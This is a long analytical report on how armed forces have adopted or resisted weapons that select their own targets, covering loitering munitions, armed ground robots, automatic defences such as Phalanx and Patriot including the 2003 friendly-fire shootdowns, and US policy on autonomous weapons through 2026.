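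Radars are unusually easy targets for a machine. Their signals reveal their position, and military radar signals differ from most civilian ones. A weapon that homes in on radar can help even if it never attacks, because a crew that switches off its radar to survive can no longer use it to guide missiles at aircraft.

The Harpy is therefore an exception to the claim that armed forces won't buy weapons that choose their own targets. However, Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

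The Harop, a relative of the Harpy, has a camera and a data link, so an operator can look at a target, choose it and break off the attack. It can stay up for as long as six hours. Public sources don't establish why the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, added the operator. Buyers may have wanted more control. But a camera also makes it possible to find targets that a Harpy cannot, including radars that have stopped transmitting, and in the 2000s software was much worse than a person at recognising a parked launcher on video. The Harop would therefore make sense even for a buyer who had no objection to the Harpy's autonomy.

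Britain modified its Brimstone missile because the original could not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, which required a person to pick each target. The Royal Air Force had ordered the missile to stop columns of tanks. Aircrew could set where its search should begin, launch it towards an area, and leave its small radar to find vehicles with the right radar signature. In 2008 Britain ordered an urgent modification that added a laser seeker, so that the crew could mark one vehicle and keep the laser on it until impact.

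People did take back the choice of target in that war, but the Taliban had no tank columns, and a seeker designed to recognise armour was of little use against a man on a motorbike, whatever the rules allowed. The modified missile also kept its radar, which suggests that the RAF still trusted the technology for the kind of battle it was designed for.

### Machines that armed forces let choose

Armed forces have accepted quite a lot of target selection by machines under other names. The American CBU-105 is a bomb casing that steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small charges called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to select and attack an armoured vehicle. The officer who orders the attack chooses the group, but no one chooses which vehicle each skeet hits. The Air Force fielded the weapon in 1999 and used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with an effect Work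 calls "devastating".

By his figures, one CBU-105 covers about 460 by 150 metres, or seven hectares. The LOCAAS search box was 160 square kilometres, more than 2,000 times as large. An officer with a recent photograph can have a good idea of what stands in seven hectares, and the skeets fall too quickly for much to change, but nobody can know what will drive through 160 square kilometres in the next half hour. If that is why one weapon passed and the other failed, the objection was more to uncertainty about what the weapon would meet than to the amount of choice left to the machine.

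The US Navy's Captor mine, introduced in 1979, fits this explanation, although it could wait a long time for a target. The Navy planned to anchor it to the seabed in deep water to attack Soviet submarines. Its sonar filtered out surface ships. When the mine detected a submarine's sound, it released a torpedo, which chased the target with no further human involvement. Work judges the risk of a wrong attack extremely low, since no civilians travelled underwater there and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The mine could wait so long because it stayed in one place and almost nothing else around it resembled its target.

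The United States has since retired its torpedo mines, but Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had one in service. They consider these mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, because the torpedo leaves the spot a person chose and follows its target.

Crews usually fire homing torpedoes and air-to-air missiles at a target they have already found, so these weapons have little searching to do. According to Barry Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), armed forces also adopted them early because they had no good alternative, so they put up with unreliable ones. An unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine, which can turn, dive or climb, so American submariners began adopting homing torpedoes before the Second World War had ended. Fighter crews kept the radar-guided Sparrow missile despite its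 dismal performance in Vietnam, and it became dependable only after solid-state electronics replaced vacuum tubes.

Barry Watts also found resistance to laser-guided bombs, which a person aims at a particular bridge or building. The bombs proved effective against North Vietnam in 1972, but the Air Force did not wholeheartedly adopt them until 1991, partly because its fighter pilots prized their own skill at dive bombing. The bombs' need for clear air also gave the pilots a technical excuse. Slow adoption of a missile that searches for its own targets is therefore not enough to show that its users feared letting it choose them.

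Militaries did not always buy weapons that searched small areas for distinctive targets, either. The US Army planned a missile that would carry six gliding submunitions about 300 kilometres, where each could search for armoured vehicles. It fielded the missile, but without those submunitions. Tacit Rainbow, an American loitering weapon designed to attack radars, never got past the experimental stage. Work gives no reason for the Army's decision, and Scharre and Horowitz give none for Tacit Rainbow, so neither case is evidence for or against a preference for human control.

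### Changing a missile's target in flight

After TASM, the Navy tried to build a single Tomahawk that could hit both ships and land targets. Options for the design included a seeker that acquired targets by itself and a data link for changing the target in flight. The Navy cancelled the project in May 1996 because it was too expensive, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of American missiles. The cheaper missile that replaced it had the data link but not the seeker.

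That missile, the Tactical Tomahawk, entered service in 2004. Its controllers can redirect it over a satellite link to any of 15 stored targets or to new coordinates. It can also circle while its camera sends back pictures, so a person can look at the target area and reconsider. In one test, special forces on an island supplied a target's position, and a missile launched from a cruiser off California destroyed the target, according to Shephard Media's *Tomahawk Test Demonstrates Time-Critical Use*.

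The link solved a practical problem as well as a moral one. A missile that flies for an hour may arrive after its target has left, and the Navy could use the link to send it new coordinates instead of wasting it. A link also need not make a large weapon unaffordable. The Navy set out to make the new missile for about half the price of the old one. In 2016 the Pentagon paid about $1.36 million for each Tomahawk, so the hypothetical $10,000 link that would have added a third to the price of LOCAAS would have added less than 1 per cent.

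The anti-ship Tomahawk has since returned. In 2020 the Navy began upgrading its Tomahawks with better communications and a way to find targets when satellite navigation fails. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, connects this work with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, a version with a seeker for moving ships. The Navy evidently still wanted a long-range missile that finds a ship at the end of its flight, but unlike with the earlier version, people can send this one new information on the way.

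### Anti-ship missiles and loitering munitions in 2026

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which American bombers and naval fighters have carried since the late 2010s, comes closer to what TASM was meant to do. The crew assigns it a ship or group of ships before launch. On the way, a receiver detects the ships' radar signals, and near the end an infrared camera helps identify the right vessel. LRASM has a data link, but its designers meant it to finish the attack even if jamming cut the link. The Pentagon has treated it as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target.

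How well that description fits depends on how much the missile has to search. CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs forum, argues that a salvo of anti-ship missiles flying side by side can sweep much of the area where a ship might be and resolve the uncertainty about its location without outside help. If each seeker watched a strip 20 kilometres wide, eight missiles would cover 160 kilometres, almost the full width of the circle in the TASM example. They could then attack using information that would have been inadequate for a single missile in 1985. A person would still have specified the target ship, but the missiles alone would identify it among the ships they found.

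Loitering munitions have spread much further than LOCAAS or TASM ever did, and most have an operator. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types that at least 16 countries had acquired. The makers advertise most of them as needing a person to authorise each strike, with a link that lets the operator watch the target and call off the attack. Other weapons in service can attack without that authorisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-class munitions and the defensive guns and missiles on warships among fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

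Long flight time is no longer rare or expensive in a weapon. The United States first used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone of the general kind that both sides have used in Ukraine, in combat during strikes on Iran in early 2026. Navy Matters' *US Uses One-Way Attack Drones Against Iran* (2026) gives it a range of about 800 kilometres and a cruising speed of 137 kilometres an hour. At that speed it can fly for almost six hours, twelve times as long as LOCAAS could. The sensor and software that its owner installs determine whether such a drone searches for a target or flies to set coordinates.

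The makers' descriptions of human control also call for some caution. Bode and Watts worry that approval can become a formality when software has already found the target and the operator has little other information. A brochure that advertises an abort button doesn't show how many seconds the operator has to press it, or how clear the picture is.

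## Why have armed ground robots stayed under remote control?

The Condor drone could fly from take-off to landing under computer control in the 1980s, but forty years later most armed ground robots still needed a person to steer them around obstacles such as ditches. For most of that time, nobody could build a machine that drove itself across a battlefield, so the use of remote control on the ground is weak evidence of what armies want. The few cases in which an army had a self-driving machine that worked and still held it back are better evidence.

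### What makes the ground harder than the air

An aircraft at 3,000 metres has almost nothing to collide with, and its autopilot mainly has to hold a height, a speed and a heading. A ground vehicle has to judge every few metres whether mud will bear its weight, whether grass hides a rock, and whether a dark strip is a shadow or a trench.

Trenches are hard to see from a camera close to the ground. Suppose a robot's camera is one metre above the ground and a trench one metre wide lies ten metres ahead. The camera can see only the top ten centimetres of the trench's far wall. From 20 metres away, it can see only the top five centimetres. At 15 kilometres an hour, the robot would cover the last ten metres to the trench in 2.4 seconds.

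Battlefields lack the traffic laws and road markings that guide self-driving cars. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), engineers must therefore either put the computing power needed for autonomy on the robot, which makes it more expensive and complex, or leave it elsewhere and rely on a data link that may fail.

Radio control links fail more often near the ground. Over perfectly smooth terrain, a link's maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. An operator with a two-metre antenna could reach a drone at 3,000 metres from about 230 kilometres away, but a robot with a one-metre antenna from only about 10 kilometres. A hill or a row of houses can reduce that to a few hundred metres. A satellite link avoids many of these obstacles, and Ukraine is converting Humvees to remote control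 over the Starlink satellite network (Amir, 2026, *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*).

A drone that loses its link can circle or fly a preset route home. A ground robot that loses its link and stops in the open is easy to destroy or capture, and it can drive home only if it can navigate by itself, which designers have found hard to achieve. Remote control is therefore less dependable on the ground than in the air, and autonomy is harder to build.

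An armed ground robot also works within metres of friendly soldiers and civilians, so if its gun turns the wrong way, it may point at the infantry the robot is supporting.

### Radio tanks and the Goliath

In the 1930s the Soviet army converted light tanks to radio control and armed them with machine guns and flamethrowers. The tanks carried no cameras, so a crew in a second tank had to follow within about 1,500 metres and steer by eye. The army used the radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 and stopped using them early in the war with Germany.

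Germany's Goliath was a knee-high tracked vehicle that carried 60 to 100 kilograms of explosive. A soldier steered it to a tank or bunker by a cable about 650 metres long, then detonated it. Nobody could jam the cable, but shellfire could cut it. Washington Monthly (2026) calls the early German, Soviet and American machines rudimentary prototypes, but German factories built more than 7,000 Goliaths. The three armies could not have chosen autonomy, because no machine of the period could recognise a road, let alone a target.

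### SWORDS in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Foster-Miller had built them by fitting machine guns to its Talon, a tracked robot that soldiers used to defuse roadside bombs. Each weighed about 57 kilograms and carried 350 rounds, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). A human operator made all targeting decisions. The operator, up to 800 metres away, identified a target on video and pressed a button to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

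The robots never fired in combat. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, says the Army never authorised their use in combat. Foster-Miller's Robert Quinn told National Defense, a defence-industry magazine, that senior leaders were uncomfortable with combat missions for safety reasons and had the robots put in fixed positions. Quinn asked why the Army didn't "just put it on a tripod". He also described a circular problem in which the Army had no tactics for armed robots and couldn't work any out until it had enough robots to train with.

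The gun had also moved without a command, though it had fired no improper shots, according to Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes. Gizmodo reported that Fahey thought this might set the programme back by 10 to 20 years, and that the Army had recalled the robots. The recall is doubtful, because a Pentagon official said in a 2008 follow-up by Popular Mechanics that the robots were still in Iraq and had made no unexpected movements during the deployment.

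An engineer can usually trace a stray movement to a wire or a motor and fix it, but the Army kept the robots behind sandbags and never fielded the 80 more it had planned to buy. Some front-line officers were more enthusiastic, and the commander of the brigade that had the three robots asked for 20 more, according to StrategyPage. Senior leaders also had practical worries. *Gun-toting robots* points out that a child with a baseball bat could sneak up on the robot and defeat it.

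The Army didn't want SWORDS moving around with a loaded gun, even though a person was in the loop for every shot. The case clearly shows commanders' distrust of the robot, but it is poor evidence that they distrusted autonomy.

### Sentry guns

A sentry gun stays in one place, so it doesn't need to drive, and a cable can connect it to its operator. It is also a more direct test of whether armies will let a machine fire at people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which Israel used along the border with Gaza.

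All three search with ordinary and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can reportedly lock on to a person from three kilometres away in daylight and 2.2 kilometres at night. None could tell a soldier from a civilian, though the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender.

The SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech alert an operator, who can question and warn the intruder through the gun's audio equipment before deciding whether to fire. Each SGR-A1 needed at least an operator and a commander, so it hardly saved labour. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that South Korea never placed it in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, although people often describe it as guarding the zone.

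DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II gun to do everything itself, including warning the intruder and firing. Prospective buyers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes, with a person in, on or out of the loop. In the in-the-loop mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM said every customer had chosen this mode.

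This is the best evidence from ground robots that buyers want a person to decide, because the autonomous mode existed and the customers turned it down. But it comes from a manufacturer with a handful of customers, and those customers had a sound technical reason. They used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites, where a person walking towards the fence might be a lost driver or an employee. A gun that reacts to body heat can't tell these people from an attacker. Paying someone to watch a screen is also a small expense compared with the harm from one wrong shot, so even a customer with no principled objection to autonomy could reasonably have chosen the password.

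### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9, a tracked robot the size of a small tank, failed for simpler reasons. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the robot's trials in Syria at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

The robot tank Russia used in Syria had an official remote-control range of 2.9 kilometres, but among scattered buildings the control link worked only to 300 or 400 metres, where the enemy could probably see and shoot at the control vehicle. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*. The tank's suspension also kept breaking.

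The gun and sensors were not stabilised, so they were useless while the vehicle was moving. Even when it stood still, there were long delays after the operator's command to fire. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) adds that the robot could do little by itself after losing the signal and had limited ability to find and identify enemies without a person.

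Russia adopted the robot in January 2019 despite this failure (Keller 2019, *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*), so commanders' distrust can't explain the failure. The trials gave the designers a reason to want more autonomy. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, they began work on electronics that would let the robot do more on its own, so that its operators could stay further from the fighting.

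### Two American programmes that ran out of support

Future Combat Systems, which the US Army began developing in 2003, was meant to link crewed vehicles, drones and ground robots in one network. The Army planned a large armed robot and a smaller one with a gun and anti-tank missiles. Both would do much of their own driving while soldiers controlled the weapons. The Army dropped the larger robot in 2007 to save money. In 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the programme's crewed vehicles, and the Army ended the smaller armed robot in 2011. The robots were part of a vast and troubled programme, so we can infer little from their cancellation about whether officers would have trusted them.

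The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It planned light, medium and heavy versions, and in January 2020 it chose QinetiQ and Textron to build the first prototypes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. It later settled on a common chassis and developed the software as a separate programme.

Textron's Ripsaw M3 won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition in March 2025, according to sources in Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025), but the Army never made the award. Within about two months a general told staff by email that development would stop and that "the future of the robotic software program is unknown", according to a Breaking Defense report reproduced on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2025). The Army cancelled a new helicopter engine and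 a surveillance drone in the same round of cuts, according to Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*.

By August 2025 the Army had started a replacement effort based on commercial vehicles, with a price limit of $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. The limit suggests that the Army still wanted robots but not expensive ones. Research on autonomy has also continued. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports an experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

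### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine has put ground robots into service in large numbers, which none of these programmes managed. Its robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The October figure was 31,398, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TechUnity's AetherLink GS Gives 25+ Ground-Robot Makers One Control Layer* (2026). The defence minister planned to order 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025.

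*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 kilometres away. A drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another case, the army lost six robots trying to reach a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back.

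The armed robots are few by comparison, but they do fight. One unit of the same brigade, NC13, held a position for 45 days with a single robot carrying a machine gun. In nine months the unit carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, according to Tucha's (2026) interview with its commander, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. The commander says that two robots carrying explosives can destroy a dugout that would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

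People still control these machines. An official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told UNITED24 Media, a state-run outlet, that the operator steers the robot remotely, watches what it does and makes the key decisions. Ukrainian companies do sell target recognition modules for the gun turrets of ground robots, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bidochko describes a robot with AI-assisted targeting that landed from an uncrewed boat in July 2026 and engaged targets. Such software can point out a suspected soldier or keep the gun on him while the operator still decides whether to fire.

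Driving is changing faster. Ukrainian troops scanned one route with a laser, built a 3D map, and had a robot cover almost 20 kilometres of the route with nobody steering, so the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Scanning in advance makes unfamiliar ground much easier to handle, though the map won't show shell craters made after the scan.

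The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore sells a module, AI KIT, that lets a robot continue along its route or return to base when jamming or terrain cuts the link (InternetUA, *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування*, 2026). Tencore says the module has driven robots on a 17-hour front-line route, which it calls a world first (Katola, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, 2026). *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (Militarnyi, 2026) cites a combat unit's statistics for the claim that the module saves more than 30 per cent of robots. One unit's figures aren't enough to tell how much of that saving came from the module rather than from easier routes or fewer Russian drones, but a saving half as large would still give commanders a strong reason to buy it.

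### Distrust depends on the alternative

The Soviet tanks, the Goliath and the Uran-9 depended on their operators for engineering reasons, and the two American programmes ended mainly because of money and changing priorities. Distrust by the people in charge is clear only for SWORDS and the Super aEgis II. The US Army doubted that SWORDS, a remotely controlled gun, was safe to move around, while DODAAM's customers for the Super aEgis II doubted that a machine should decide to shoot.

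Ukraine's experience suggests that armies will accept unreliable robots when the alternative is dangerous enough for their soldiers. SWORDS was meant for guard duty that a soldier could do at a tolerable risk, so its possible faults counted heavily against it. Ukrainian soldiers may have to walk as far as 25 kilometres under drones to reach a position, and their commanders accept robots that break down, lose contact and sometimes never arrive. The commanders have been slower to let robots decide when to fire, because a robot that picks the wrong target may kill their own men, while one that takes a wrong turn is usually the only loss.

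## Where have armed forces let machines fire on their own, and under what rules?

Since 1980, warships have carried guns that can choose their own targets. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile can each detect an object, classify it as a threat and fire at it without anyone approving the shot. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons of this kind. Navies and armies have kept these weapons for decades and used them in war, which is the best evidence against the claim that armed forces won't let machines choose what to attack.

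### From detection to firing

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount on the ship's deck with two radars of its own. When the first radar, which searches, finds an object, a computer works out the object's speed and course and whether it could hit the ship. If so, the second radar tracks the object, and the gun opens fire when the object comes within about 1.5 kilometres. The second radar also follows the bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops and the search resumes.

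Phalanx selects targets by how they move and doesn't check whether they are friendly, so a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship can qualify as a target. The crew controls the gun mainly by choosing its mode. In automatic mode, the gun fires on its own, but a sailor can stop it with a hold-fire button. In a more cautious mode, it tracks the target but waits for a sailor to fire.

Aegis, which American destroyers and several allied navies use, defends a far larger area with missiles. Its radar can follow more than a hundred objects at once. Officers write its rules, called doctrine statements, in advance. A rule might cover any object that approaches from the north, flies below 100 metres at more than 900 kilometres an hour, and doesn't answer a radio query asking whether it is friendly. The commander sets what happens when an object matches. In the most automatic setting, the ship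 fires at the object unless a sailor intervenes, and a single switch blocks every launch.

Patriot defends places on land, such as air bases, against aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017) describes how it works in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. A radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The crew adds information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in both modes.

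An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing else flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. Crews first used that mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to work through each step.

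### Why these weapons were acceptable

The first reason is lack of time. A radar 16 metres up can first detect a missile flying four metres above the sea when it is about 25 kilometres away, by the radio range formula in the section on ground robots. At 300 metres a second, the missile reaches the ship in a little over 80 seconds, and at three times that speed in 27. By the time it comes within range of Phalanx, the slower missile is five seconds away and the faster one less than two, which is too little time for anyone to look at a screen, think and press a button.

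In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and never fired. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile that had come within about 1.6 kilometres of the ship.

Automatic fire is also less risky against missiles. They carry nobody, and few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, so a wrong shot usually wastes only ammunition. But during an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected safely.

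The crew also stays with the weapon, knows roughly which ships and aircraft are nearby, and can switch the gun off when a helicopter approaches. A captain who leaves Phalanx off may lose the ship and its crew, while an army that holds back a searching munition loses, at worst, a chance to destroy a truck.

These reasons fit the earlier finding that armed forces worried about what a searching weapon might encounter. Phalanx has a range of 1.5 kilometres, so it covers about seven square kilometres around a ship, and the ship's officers are watching that same water. The LOCAAS munition, which the US Air Force never fielded, was meant to search an unwatched area of 160 square kilometres.

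Keeping the decision with people doesn't prevent deadly mistakes either. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered the launch. A commander who knew about this could reasonably have trusted the computer more than the crew.

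### Two friendly aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an electronic query, but the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly didn't respond. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

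The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, covering many types from around the world instead of just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. According to the inquiry, the crew chose to launch, so having a person in the loop didn't prevent the first mistake.

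Commanders then wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the system. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters who coordinated several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the position the computer had predicted for the target. It destroyed a US Navy F-18 there, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

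The precaution that commanders added after the first shooting contributed to the second, because it gave them a step that seemed like preparation but acted as an order to fire.

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction was still broadly in place when he wrote in 2017.

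An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army later added more checks before firing, put similar incidents into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It didn't lengthen the training substantially, and similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

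### Did trust or software cause the shootings?

Hawley blames the Army for trusting Patriot without understanding it. After 1991 the Army believed that the system worked, so it came to rely on the automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. It drilled operators in fixed procedures and missed how much their job had changed, because supervising a machine is a different task from operating one, and people are bad at it. A general described the work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In that minute an operator who has done almost nothing all day must work out what is happening, guess why the computer classified the object as it did, and decide whether to overrule it.

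Patriot's design made this harder because its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control. He had warned of such failures in a 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley therefore has some stake in this explanation, but his prediction is also unusually good evidence for it because he made it 11 years before the event.

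In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame for military accidents of this kind on how armed forces buy and build their software. Officials fix the requirements at the start, and contractors build to them. Operators get little say until late, when changes are expensive. The designers may therefore never learn how a tired crew reads a screen or what a battalion officer means by "ready".

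Hawley agrees with much of this. He calls the same process an "irreversible waterfall", in which information flows only one way, and says that tests before 2003 had already produced some of the same kinds of incident. The two men differ mainly in emphasis. The F-18 case fits Hawley's account better, because a crew that understood the automatic mode would have known that making a launcher ready meant firing it, though a designer who had watched a battalion at work might have added a warning. The Tornado case fits the software account better, because narrower criteria might have prevented the computer's label from appearing, though a crew with a minute to decide could have questioned it.

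The number of friendly aircraft in the air also helps explain why Patriot shot two of them down. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in airspace watched by some 60 Patriot units. Patriot may have had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If it had two million and was wrong once in a million, it would have produced two false targets, which matches the number of friendly aircraft it shot down. By Hawley's count, Patriot made only 11 engagements in the war, so those two were 18 per cent of the total. When real attacks are rare and friendly aircraft are common, even an extremely reliable classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it identifies a target.

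Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on checking each missile will be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He treats too little trust in the computer as a failure, as well as too much. He wants crews to practise on hard cases so that they learn when the computer is likely to be wrong. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training. After the shootings, the military's advisers asked for more human control over a weapon the Army had already accepted, but they did not ask the Army to give it up.

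### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does.

The main condition is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. People can exercise their judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, so the standard doesn't require constant control. An officer who sends a munition to hunt for tanks might meet the standard in an empty desert but not over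 a town.

The directive requires developers to show through testing that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator what to do. If developers change the software, they must test it again. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and know how to switch it on and off, which would have helped the tactical director who gave the order in April 2003.

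Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 version, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of purchasing for the second. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

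Weapons like Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are exempt from this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that target objects, not people, and defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 revision extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no autonomous mode.

These exemptions broadly cover what the armed forces already owned in 2012. Officials left familiar defensive weapons alone and required extra approval for new offensive ones, such as munitions that search for their own targets. That approval is hard to get, because a programme manager must persuade several senior officials to give it. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the American military doesn't currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. There were no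 reports to the contrary when the article was published in July 2026, but the Pentagon hadn't said so directly.

### The revision and the Senate's rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and should fit a general policy that military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack, nor does it require the Pentagon to drop the standard of human judgement.

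The update was due by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, and public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so its provisions on exemptions and senior review are also unclear.

Senators meanwhile tried to write their own rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, which has a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Most of the section comes from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The section also includes substantial parts of a bill by the Democrats Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam.

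The draft measure covered in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would bar the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track or target individuals in the United States. It would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons only when that force lacks "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase the directive already uses, so it is less of a ban than the headline suggests. The Arms Control Association says the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

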